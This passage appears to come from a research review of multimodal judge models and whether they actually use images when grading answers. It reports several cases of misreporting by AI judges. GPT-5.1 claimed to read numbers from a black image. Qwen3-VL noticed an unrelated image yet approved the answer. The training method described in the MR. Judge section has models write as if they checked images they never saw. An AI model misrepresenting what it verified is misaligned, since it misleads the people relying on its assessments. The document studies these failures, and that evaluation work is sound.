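- Does it state that the image is blank, missing or unrelated, or that it can't answer from this image?
- If the image is unrelated, is the response about what that image actually shows?
- Does the response describe the subject of the question as if it were visible?

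If the answer to the last question is yes, the response always counts as a mirage. Otherwise, it doesn't count as one if it acknowledges the problem or describes the unrelated image that the model actually had.

Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct wrote each caption as a single noun phrase of at most twelve words, giving the type of image and its main subject. It was instructed not to give medical findings or read text in the image. Blank images all share one fixed caption. For more than half of the other captions, the model also received some of the dataset's other questions about the same image, with their answers, as clues to what the image was. A judge of newly uploaded photographs would not have these clues.

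To test the captions, Ahmed and colleagues had the same judge re-mark 12,000 responses from four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this time with the images instead of the captions. The judge gave the same verdict both times on 97.9% of the responses.

Raw agreement can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. The judge called 31.6% of responses mirages when it had the images. A judge that never called anything a mirage would therefore agree with those verdicts 68.4% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that two unrelated sets of verdicts would reach by chance:

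κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge that never finds a mirage would get 0. With captions, the judge called 32.2% of responses mirages. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on "mirage" for 0.316 × 0.322 = 10.2% of responses and on "not a mirage" for 0.684 × 0.678 = 46.4%, so the chance agreement *p*ₑ is about 0.566. The observed agreement is 0.979, which makes kappa about 0.95, and Ahmed and colleagues report 0.951.

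This is very high agreement, and the task explains much of it. A third of the responses are about blank images, which a fixed caption describes perfectly, and the verdicts on these agreed 99.8% of the time. A few words are also enough to show that an image can't support the answer when it comes from a different field than the question, such as a document paired with a question about a biopsy. In those cases, the verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time.

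Agreement was lowest, at 95.5%, when the wrong image came from the same field as the right one. Two chest X-rays can easily get the same short caption even when only one of them supports the answer. Similarly, under these instructions, the captioner would write something like "a bar chart of annual sales" for any chart in the running example, and a judge could not use it to tell A from B. Ahmed and colleagues also did not repeat the comparison on responses to the correct images, which are what most rationale judges have to mark.

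The judge called 162 responses mirages when it had captions but not when it had images, and 93 when it had images but not when it had captions. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if captions only added random noise. One plausible cause is that some responses correctly described part of a wrong image that the caption didn't mention. A judge with only the caption couldn't confirm those descriptions, so it would be more likely to call the responses mirages. Using captions raised the overall mirage rate by only about half a percentage point.

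The verdicts from the two inputs agree closely, but they could both be wrong in the same way because GPT-5.5 produced both sets. Ahmed and colleagues therefore compared the caption-fed judge with human labels on 420 responses, and kappa was only 0.628. The judge found 95.7% of the responses that people called mirages, but people agreed with only 60.4% of the mirages it reported. Part of this disagreement comes from garbled responses, which the judge's rule counts as mirages and people labelled separately. Counting them as mirages in the human labels too raises kappa to 0.837.

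### A caption beside the image

A judge that sees the image can also write its own caption and use it as notes. Zou and colleagues tested this as a baseline for their own method. The judge first captions the image without seeing the two candidate answers. It then receives the question, image, caption and both answers, and picks the better answer.

The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each of eight judges agreed with people, for two sets of human preferences. One is the set from Chen and colleagues. The other, VL-RewardBench, has 1,247 pairs chosen because several small models make errors on them.

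| Judge | Chen and colleagues' pairs, image only | With own caption added | VL-RewardBench, image only | With own caption added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45 | 65.79 | 61.12 | 59.36 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.92 | 66.90 | 56.25 | 56.65 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 67.63 | 68.04 | 57.55 | 57.33 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.28 | 66.73 | 59.46 | 59.94 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.35 | 65.67 | 56.01 | 57.07 |
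| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.21 | 54.69 | 44.76 | 46.24 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95 | 58.88 | 48.83 | 49.29 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.19 | 59.07 | 54.72 | 54.49 |

Accuracy rose in eight of the sixteen comparisons and fell in the other eight. No change was larger than 1.8 points, and the average change was less than 0.1 points.

This isn't surprising, because the judge could already get everything in the caption from the image. The caption could help only by making the judge write down visual facts before the candidate answers influence it. That works only if the judge writes down the facts that turn out to matter.

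Zou and colleagues illustrate the failure with a photograph of a park and a question asking for the park's name. One answer correctly states that the name isn't visible. The other gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge's caption doesn't mention whether any name is visible, and the judge picks the answer with the invented inscription. Captions usually list what is in a picture and leave out what isn't, so they don't help much in detecting invented details. This caption would have exposed the false answer only if it had mentioned that the bench has no writing on it.

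As with an incomplete reference, the judge must accept or reject claims that the caption doesn't cover. In the park example, it accepted an invented detail. The uneven disagreements in Ahmed and colleagues' test look more like the judge rejecting accurate details.

Having the judge write more about the image first can even make its judgments worse. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V work through the image and the instruction in three steps before judging. Its correlation with human scores was 0.299, compared with 0.557 for the ordinary procedure, and its pairwise accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 80.6%. The three-step runs covered only a selected subset, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the judge misunderstands the image in an early step, the mistake carries over into its verdict.

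### Training a judge on reasoning written from descriptions

Captions can also influence a judge that never receives one in use. In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) wanted a vision-language model to reason at length before choosing the best of several responses. Vision-language models at the time were poor at writing such reasoning and text-only reasoning models were good at it, so they had a text-only model write examples of judging and trained the vision-language model to imitate them.

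They started with existing questions about images and treated the answer in each dataset as the best response. A vision-language model then wrote worse versions of it by adding errors, such as a misread number, a missing point or a wrong calculation. This gave them multiple-choice questions with a known best choice, and they built the reasoning for these questions in three stages:

1. A vision-language model writes a detailed description of the image.
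2. A text-only reasoning model receives the description, the question and the candidate responses, along with a hint about which response is best. Its instructions are to reason as if it were deciding independently.
3. Another language model edits the result. It removes any mention of the hint and changes references to "the image description" into references to "the image".

Pi and colleagues include the hint because descriptions sometimes lack the detail needed to choose correctly. But in those cases the reasoning model has no visual grounds for the choice it has to justify. Suppose the candidates are rationales A and B, the description is "a bar chart showing growth in sales", and the hint points to A. The reasoning model might write that, according to the description, the bars stand at 40 and 55, which editing would change to "the image shows bars at 40 and 55". The statement is true,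 but the model took the numbers from A, the rationale it had to defend.

The editing could also make a true statement false. If the reasoning model wrote "the description gives no values for the bars", a simple replacement would produce "the image gives no values for the bars", even if the image shows them. Both examples are hypothetical, and when the description does contain the values, the edited text can fairly describe a real check. The vision-language model receives the image during training, so it can learn to connect accurate statements with what is visible. From the other training examples, it may learn to write as though it had checked something when no model had.

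Training on this reasoning did improve the judge's choices. Pi and colleagues trained some judges by reinforcement learning alone and others on the written reasoning before reinforcement learning. The extra stage raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 72.7% to 75.5%. On the pairs that test for hallucination, where checking the image should matter most, its accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 83.2%. The 3-billion-parameter judge gained more on those pairs, from 78.8% to 81.6%, so the pattern wasn't consistent across the two sizes.

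The benchmark counts correct choices, and the reinforcement learning reward adds only a small bonus for correct formatting. Neither depends on whether the judge's statements about the image are true, so a judge that chooses correctly but invents its reason gets the same score as one that read the image.

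## How much does the verdict change when the image is removed or replaced?

A judge that receives the image may still decide from the text. To test this, researchers run the same judge twice on the same responses, once with the image and once without it or with a different image. For example, a judge that reads a bar chart to choose between two rationales can only guess once the chart is removed, while a judge that relies on the wording should make the same choice as before.

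### Accuracy with and without the image

Zou and colleagues made this into a measure called the image reliance score. It uses pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one:

image reliance score = (accuracy with the image) − (accuracy without the image)

They ran six judges on VL-RewardBench and on 7,756 pairs from Chen and colleagues. The table here gives each judge's accuracy without the image and the resulting score, in percentage points. Accuracies with the image are the image-only figures in the earlier table on captions. On the pairs from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy was 66.45% with the image and 65.46% without it, a score of 0.99.

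| Judge | Chen and colleagues' pairs, accuracy without image | Image reliance score | VL-RewardBench, accuracy without image | Image reliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.94 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 2.52 |
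| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 1.88 |

The scores range from −1.01 to 4.02. GPT-4o judged about 77 more of the 7,756 pairs correctly with the image, while two judges did slightly better without it. These judges are old by late 2026. GPT-4o was released in 2024 and the others between 2023 and 2025.

### Not needed or not used?

The gap may be small because the judge didn't need the image. Some pairs can be decided from the text, for instance when one response contains a false subtraction like the one in rationale C, and even careful study of the image wouldn't help the judge on those pairs. The gap may also be small because the judge didn't use something in the image that determined which response was better.

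The score can also be small because changes cancel out. Suppose a judge gets 665 of 1,000 pairs right with the image and 655 without it. The image may have changed only 10 verdicts, or it may have corrected 345 wrong verdicts and made 335 right ones wrong, which is 680 changes with the same gap of one percentage point. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves that the difference in accuracy can't exceed the share of verdicts that change, but can be much smaller.

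*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in labels largely cancelled out in a task where the image should make no difference. Thirteen vision-language models labelled how figuratively a sentence used a phrase such as "kicked the bucket", and were told to ignore any picture. Adding a picture that matched the phrase's meaning in the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. But agreement with the human majority stayed about the same, at 54.4% with no picture, 53.7% with the matching one and 54.7% with the misleading one.

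When a model gave different labels with the two pictures, the label moved toward the meaning shown only 37% of the time. So receiving an image can change many of a judge's verdicts even if the judge doesn't use the image's content. Rationale judges may behave differently, because the image is supposed to matter in their task. But to interpret the small gaps that Zou and colleagues found, we need to know which pairs required the image.

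### When the more informative answer is wrong

Zou and colleagues sorted the pairs by informativeness, which they define as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. GPT-4o saw the question and both answers, but not the image, and was told to pick the more informative answer and ignore correctness. People who did the same for 100 pairs from each benchmark agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of the pairs from one and 94% from the other.

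This split the answer pairs into those where people preferred the more informative answer and those where they preferred the less informative one, presumably because the other contained a mistake. One pair in the second group is about the text at the top of a book's left page. The preferred answer gives only the heading, while the other describes both pages at length and mistakes a photo caption for the heading. GPT-4o chose the longer answer even though it had the image.

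Informativeness bias is the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two groups:

informativeness bias = (accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer) − (accuracy when they preferred the less informative one)

The table shows results for five judges, all given the image, on the pairs from Chen and colleagues. The last column is the plain average of the two accuracies, which is the accuracy each judge would have if the groups were the same size.

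| Judge | More informative answer preferred | Less informative answer preferred | Informativeness bias | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 56.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 53.9 |

The second group makes up only 32% of the pairs, which hides how badly the judges do on it. For GPT-4o, the overall accuracy is

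0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 = 66.4%

If the second group made up half of the pairs, the same judge would score

0.50 × 85.3 + 0.50 × 26.3 = 55.8%

which is not far above a coin toss.

A rule that ignores the image and always picks the more informative answer would be right on about 68% of the original pairs. None of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues ran with the image did that well, and the best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, was right on 67.6%. Accuracy on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether a judge looks at images.

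GPT-4o's choices depended mostly on which answer was more informative. It chose that answer 85.3% of the time when people preferred it and 73.7% of the time when they didn't, a difference of less than 12 percentage points.

Both explanations for the small gap are therefore partly right. On about two-thirds of the pairs, the judge could do well without the image because the text favoured the right answer. On the rest, the text favoured the wrong answer, and GPT-4o chose that answer almost three-quarters of the time even though it had the image.

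The image raised accuracy more in the second group than in the first for every judge Zou and colleagues compared. They also report, as a separate finding, that removing the image increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. These are the same result, because by definition the change in bias equals the difference between the two groups' gains in accuracy.

This also shows how an overall gap can understate the image's effect. If GPT-4o's bias had grown by 10 points without the image, its overall gain of 0.99 points would combine a 7.8-point gain in the second group with a 2.2-point loss in the first.

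The split calls for caution because GPT-4o both sorted the pairs and served as a judge, so the sorting reflects that judge's own idea of a fuller answer. Llama shows nearly the same pattern, though, so this can't be the whole explanation. People may also have preferred some of the shorter answers because they were brief, not because they were accurate.

Zou and colleagues also corrected human labels they considered wrong. In one pair about the number of flags in a picture, people had preferred the answer 27 to the answer that there were too many to count. The picture clearly shows far more than 27, so a precise but false answer had misled people too. Corrections like this can move pairs into the second group, which makes the standard stricter than the original annotators'.

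A judge can have a low bias and still be inaccurate. A coin toss has no informativeness bias, since it is right half the time in both groups. Phi-4-multimodal has the lowest bias in the table and also the lowest average accuracy.

### Is it just a preference for longer answers?

More informative answers are usually longer, and earlier research had found that judges tend to favour longer answers. Zou and colleagues measured length bias in the same way, by comparing a judge's accuracy when people preferred the longer answer with its accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. On the pairs from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o had a length bias of 32.9 points and an informativeness bias of 59.0. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the figures were 9.9 and 40.6.

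They then made the answers in each pair about equally long. GPT-4o padded the shorter answer by repeating its content or making it wordier, without adding information. They kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by no more than about five words. This is how informativeness bias changed:

| Judge | Chen and colleagues' pairs, before | After | VL-RewardBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
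| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

Length accounts for some of the bias, but most of it remains. The remainder may be somewhat overstated, because padding makes an answer worse to read. In the second group, the padded answer is usually the one people had preferred, and a judge might reject it for its repetition. The experiment supports the claim that informativeness matters apart from length, but it is weaker support for the paper's further claim that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias.

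### Correcting both answers before comparing them

One possible remedy is to have the judge answer the question itself and use its answer as a reference. Zou and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% in the second group but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% in the first, and overall accuracy dropped slightly. The judge began rejecting true details that its own short answer didn't mention. In one case, it marked down an answer for correctly describing where some street signs stood.

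Their own method, BIRCH, builds the reference from the two candidate answers:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image. It corrects errors, removes claims that the image doesn't support, and notes what it removed and why.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, called the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor, with the image still available, and picks the better one.

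For example, if one answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747 but the image doesn't show enough to tell, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact model can't be confirmed. The anchor covers the details in both answers, so the judge can check each one against it. A caption written beforehand doesn't allow this, which fits the small and inconsistent effect of captions in the same experiments.

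BIRCH improved all eight judges on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. The table shows the judges' accuracy on the pairs from Chen and colleagues before and after BIRCH.

| Judge | Overall, before | After | More informative answer preferred, before | After | Less informative answer preferred, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 90.1 | 26.3 | 45.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 | 73.4 | 79.9 | 83.4 | 39.3 | 52.0 |
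| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 75.1 | 82.2 | 86.6 | 29.3 | 50.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 71.2 | 80.4 | 82.9 | 33.3 | 46.2 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 | 63.1 | 68.6 | 71.9 | 39.1 | 44.4 |

Most of the gain came from the second group, but accuracy also rose in the first. Since BIRCH involves no training and no outside reference, this is good evidence that the judges could already have made better use of the image. Even with BIRCH, though, three of the five judges are right less than half the time in the second group, and the other two are right barely more than half the time.

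The method can fail if the judge writes a bad anchor or disregards a good one. In one example, a chart showed 5,200 million likes for a TikTok user, but one answer gave the number as 5.2 million. GPT-4o kept the false number in its anchor and then chose the answer that matched it. In another example, the question was what was inside an oval object a boy was holding. One answer was a light gas, while the other described the balloon in detail but left out what filled it. GPT-4o correctly mentioned gas in its anchor but picked the more detailed answer.

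The first failure is a serious risk for rationales that depend on exact readings. To know which numbers to correct in rationales A and B, the judge would have to read the bars itself. If it misread the bars as 45 and 60, it would replace A's correct values with those.

BIRCH also takes about twice as long. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the time per pair rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds.

### Scoring a response beside a black or unrelated image

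Pairwise tests show which response a judge prefers, but not whether it would accept a response with no visual evidence. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested this by having judges score single responses from 1 to 10. The benchmark has 1,804 samples based on 29 existing datasets. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote new questions meant to require both the image and the text, and 12 people selected the best ones and rejected any that could be answered without the image.

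Each judge scores a response twice, once with the original inputs and once after a change. Five types of change should lower the score: replacing the image with a black one (205 samples), replacing it with an unrelated one (202 samples), deleting the question, swapping in an unrelated question, and removing both the question and the image.

They measure the drop with a formula called bias-deviation. If *y* is the original score and *ŷ* the score after the change, then for each sample with *y* above 1,

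deviation = max(*y* − *ŷ*, 0) / (*y* − 1)

If a score falls from 9 to 7, the deviation is 2/8, or 0.25. If it falls from 9 to 1, the deviation is 1. If it stays the same or rises, the deviation is 0. A judge's result is its average deviation over the samples.

The other four types of test make changes that shouldn't matter, such as adjusting an image's brightness or adding an irrelevant picture to a question that needs none. For these, the measure is bias-conformity:

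conformity = 1 − |*y* − *ŷ*| / max(*y* − 1, 10 − *y*)

A fall from 9 to 7 gives 0.75 here, and an unchanged score gives 1. The two measures have to be read together, because a judge that gave every response a 9 would have perfect conformity and zero deviation.

Lee and colleagues tested 26 judges, four of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 30 sets of results. The newest, including Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, were about a year old by late 2026. Here are the deviations for a selection of them:

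| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning | 0.539 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
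| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.989 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.992 |
| Average of all 30 | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 |

Every judge in the table lowered its score sharply when the response didn't fit the question, so all of them could detect a mismatch within the text. But many failed to detect or fully penalize a mismatch between the text and the image. GPT-5.1 deducted all the available points for an unrelated question, but only about 30% of them for an unrelated image.

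The best judges from Google and Anthropic did far better than those from OpenAI, so not all strong models of that period had this weakness. Training a model specifically to judge didn't solve the problem. LLaVA-Critic-72B, which was trained this way, did worse with missing and unrelated images than its 7-billion-parameter version.

The lowest deviations may be little more than noise, because the formula counts only drops in score. If a judge gives a response an 8 and its second score is equally likely to be 7 or 9, its average deviation is 0.07. GPT-4.1 mini's 0.049 is below that, so a black image may have had almost no effect on its scores.

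An unrelated image lowered scores more than a black one did in 29 of the 30 sets of results. This is reasonable, since an unrelated image can contradict a response, while a black image only fails to support it. But some judges mentioned the contradiction and disregarded it. When a question about a financial report came with a photograph of elephants, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct wrote that the photo contained no financial data but that this didn't affect the task. It then approved a calculation based on figures from the missing report.

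### Should a black image lower the score?

The benchmark counts it as a failure when a judge gives the same score after the image is replaced with a black one. This is reasonable because the questions require the image, and without it the judge can't confirm the response's claims about it. If a fault in a training system replaced images with black ones, a judge that kept giving high scores would reward claims it couldn't check.

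But the response hasn't changed, and it may still be right about the original image. A judge that lowers every score to 1 treats "can't be checked" as "wrong". A judge could also fall back on how good such responses usually are. Suppose 70% of responses are good and would get a 9 with the image, while the rest would get a 2. Without the image, a judge that can't tell them apart could sensibly give them all the average:

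0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9

The deviation is about 0.26 for a good response, whose score falls from 9 to 6.9, and 0 for a bad one, whose score rises. The average is then about 0.18, close to GPT-5.1's 0.192, so a low deviation on black images doesn't prove that a judge's scoring is unreasonable.

In individual cases, the judge's written explanation can show whether a score given without the image was a cautious estimate. One question asked for a sum along a spiral of numbers, with the total resetting to zero after every 5. GPT-5.1 gave the response 10 out of 10 with both the original image and a black one. With the black image, it wrote that the image showed the last 5 followed only by 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5.1 claimed to have checked numbers it couldn't see, so its score was not a cautious estimate.

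A judge might also keep its score because it has no way to say that it can't judge the response. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with three judges and let them answer "N/A". They left those answers out when calculating the deviation.

| Judge | Black image, deviation without N/A option | "N/A" answers when allowed | Deviation of the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.111 | 8.8% | 0.123 |
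| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.179 | 16.1% | 0.162 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 4.9% | 0.146 |

Leaving out the "N/A" answers is harsh on the judges, since declining to score is arguably the best response to a black image. But counting each one as a full deviation of 1 raises the totals only to about 0.20, 0.30 and 0.19, because the judges rarely gave that answer. GPT-5 mini could decline to score, and answered "N/A" 52% of the time when the question was missing, but when the image was black it usually gave a score anyway.

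Instructions can make a judge more sensitive to a replaced image. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to break the task into criteria, inspect each input and then combine its findings, its deviation rose from 0.111 to 0.372 on black images and from 0.183 to 0.399 on unrelated images. But its deviation on unrelated questions fell from 0.995 to 0.852, and its scores became slightly less stable under changes that shouldn't matter.

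### A missing image and a wrong image test different things

Khanbayov and Kurban tested judges with blank images and with images taken from other questions. Four proprietary judges changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when the image was blank and 57% when it was mismatched. Four general-purpose open-weight judges changed theirs more often with mismatched images (41%) than with blank ones (24%). Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that a judge that often changes its verdict when the image is blank may only be detecting that the image is missing. They therefore don't accept the gap between accuracy with and without the image as a measure of whether a judge uses what the image shows.

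Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a judge in both studies, but blanking the image had the larger effect in one and replacing it had the larger effect in the other. Khanbayov and Kurban found that it changed its verdict in 90% of cases with a blank image and 33% with a mismatched one. Lee and colleagues found that, without extended reasoning, its deviation was 0.445 for black images and 0.862 for unrelated ones.

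The two studies measure different things, since one counts changed verdicts and the other measures how far the score falls. The choice of wrong images probably matters too. Lee and colleagues drew theirs from a very mixed collection, so a financial report could be replaced by a photo of elephants. If Khanbayov and Kurban took theirs from the same dataset as the original, one bar chart would often replace another. The elephants are obviously wrong, but a judge has to read the second chart to see that it doesn't match. Ahmed and colleagues' captions similarly worked least well when the wrong image came from the same field as the right one.

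An edited image is a more precise replacement. Khanbayov and Kurban took rationales with one false visual claim and edited the images to make the claims true. For rationale B, this would mean redrawing the bars at 45 and 60. A judge that reads the bars should then change its verdict from reject to accept. Their score is how often the verdict changes after the edit, minus how often it changes when they only re-save the original image in a different form. The subtraction allows for unstable judges. The score is 1 for a judge that always follows the edit and 0 for one that never uses the image.

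A low result still doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image. The clearest example is a set of 22 questions about maps with one US state highlighted. With the original map, Llama-3.2-Vision (11B) always scored the true rationale above the false one, while judges without the map did so only 36% to 64% of the time. Yet Llama's result on the edited maps was 0. The edits lowered its average raw score from 8.2 to 6.5, but the scores rarely crossed the cut-off between accepting and rejecting.

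The researchers tested the most recent judge in that study, Gemini-3.5-Flash, in August 2026. It averaged 0.70 on edited images, compared with 0.43 for GPT-4o, so its verdicts followed the image much more often, but not always. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) also found that nearly every judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the image was blank, so the judges were getting some useful information from the original images.

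## Can a fluent explanation outweigh what the image shows?

Researchers can also keep the image the same and change the text beside it. If judges accept a wrong answer more often when it comes with a fluent explanation, the text is outweighing the image's evidence against that answer.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* ran this test in October 2026 with a benchmark called JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), which varies only the explanation and keeps the image, question and proposed answer fixed. By contrast, in the pairs that Zou and colleagues used to measure informativeness bias, the answer and the amount of detail could change together.

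### One answer, six conditions

JUPE has 250 questions, 180 in the main set and 70 in a separate easy set. They cover medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models hallucinate. The researchers sampled about 300 questions from each of six datasets and had GPT-5.4 attempt them with extended thinking. They removed every question that it got wrong or flagged as ambiguous, mislabelled or poorly illustrated, so a strong model could answer the rest.

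A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, answered the main set and got 84 questions right and 96 wrong. Its answers are the ones the judges mark. Each answer appears once with no explanation, and then with each of these:

- a plain justification, in which GPT-5.4 mini explains in 80 to 100 words why this is the answer
- a chain of thought, the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote when it produced the answer
- a persuasive argument, which rewrites that reasoning to win the reader over (82 versions per question)
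- an empty explanation, a stock paragraph that would fit any question
- a mismatched explanation, the chain of thought for a different question in the same domain

For a chart of GDP per person, the plain justification is that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's ends just above it. The empty explanation mentions "key visual elements" but names no country, and the mismatched one is about Tajikistan's share of the disease burden.

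Fourteen judge models, six proprietary and eight open-weight with 2 to 32 billion parameters, were given the image but no reference answer. They rated each answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, and the researchers counted the first two ratings as rejections. The instructions asked only whether the final answer was correct according to the image, so a judge that read every image perfectly would give the same verdict in all six conditions.

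### Judges reject fewer wrong answers, and fewer right ones

The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, so higher is better. The incorrect rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, so lower is better. These are the averages over the 14 judges:

| Explanation | Correct rejection rate (wrong answers) | Incorrect rejection rate (right answers) |
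|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The judges were lenient even without an explanation, accepting 57.6% of wrong answers. When wrong answers came with a chain of thought, they accepted 71.4%. The researchers call this effect plausibility capture, meaning that coherent text supporting an answer makes a judge more likely to accept it.

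Deliberate persuasion worked no better than an ordinary justification. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each argument contained, and those ratings did not correlate with how far the rejection rate fell. Extra words alone don't explain the effect either, because the empty explanation made judges slightly stricter. The effect seems to depend on the text supporting the particular answer being judged.

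The mismatched explanations led judges to reject more than half of the right answers. An irrelevant explanation doesn't make a right answer wrong, so the judges were evidently grading the explanation too, although their instructions mentioned only the answer.

Judges accepted 36% to 39% of wrong answers once a plausible explanation was added, even though they had called the same answers "definitely incorrect" without one. Some of those reversals are ordinary instability, since the empty explanation also reversed 10% of these rejections.

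The effect doesn't depend on GPT-5.4 mini's style. Plain justifications written by Gemini 3 Flash for the same answers lowered the correct rejection rate by 12.4 points, compared with 12.7 points for those by GPT-5.4 mini.

### Separating discrimination from leniency

A judge could reject fewer wrong answers because it has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because it has become more willing to accept answers in general. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures this ability and this willingness separately. In a jury trial example from Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, changing the instructions about reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones.

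Applied to a judge of answers, the theory works like this:

1. Each answer gives the judge some impression of being correct, which can be treated as a number. Right answers tend to produce higher numbers than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap.
2. The numbers in each group form a bell curve, and both curves have the same width.
3. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the discriminability *d′*. If it is 0, the judge can't tell the groups apart.
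4. The judge accepts every answer above some cut-off. The criterion *c* is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative value means that the judge leans towards accepting.

Both numbers follow from the two rejection rates. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, because half of the curve lies below its centre, and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Writing CRR for the correct rejection rate and IRR for the incorrect one,

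*d′* = *z*(CRR) − *z*(IRR)

*c* = ½ × [*z*(CRR) + *z*(IRR)]

Here is the calculation for the average rates without an explanation and with a chain of thought:

| | *z*(CRR) | *z*(IRR) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | *z*(0.424) = −0.192 | *z*(0.233) = −0.729 | 0.537 | −0.460 |
| Chain of thought | *z*(0.286) = −0.565 | *z*(0.117) = −1.190 | 0.625 | −0.878 |

Calculated from averages across the judges, the criterion moves by about 0.42 towards acceptance and discriminability rises by about 0.09. The paper instead calculates both measures for each judge and then averages the changes, which gives −0.45 for the criterion and +0.09 for discriminability. The results differ slightly because *z* isn't linear, so the order of averaging and transforming matters.

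If *d′* had stayed at 0.537 and only the cut-off had moved to −0.878, the judges would have rejected 27.1% of wrong answers and 12.6% of right ones. They actually rejected 28.6% and 11.7%, so the moved cut-off accounts for nearly all of the change. The judges told right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, which was not very well, but they accepted both more readily.

Explanations may still affect discriminability. The 95% confidence interval for the average change with a chain of thought runs from −0.10 to +0.31, and a loss of 0.10 would be almost a fifth of the starting value calculated above. The method also assumes that the two bell curves have equal widths. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no verdicts can't test that assumption, though graded ratings can. JUPE's judges gave graded verdicts, but the researchers reduced them to accept or reject for this analysis.

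The word "criterion" can mislead too, because the numbers would be the same if an explanation made every answer look more correct by the same amount and the judge's standard didn't change. The numbers also don't show whether a judge missed an error or noticed it and accepted the answer anyway.

### How accuracy hides the damage

Explanations reduced the judges' overall accuracy by less than two percentage points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. On the main set, adding a chain of thought led the judges to accept about 13 more of the 96 wrong answers, but also about 10 more of the 84 right ones, so the number of correct verdicts hardly changed.

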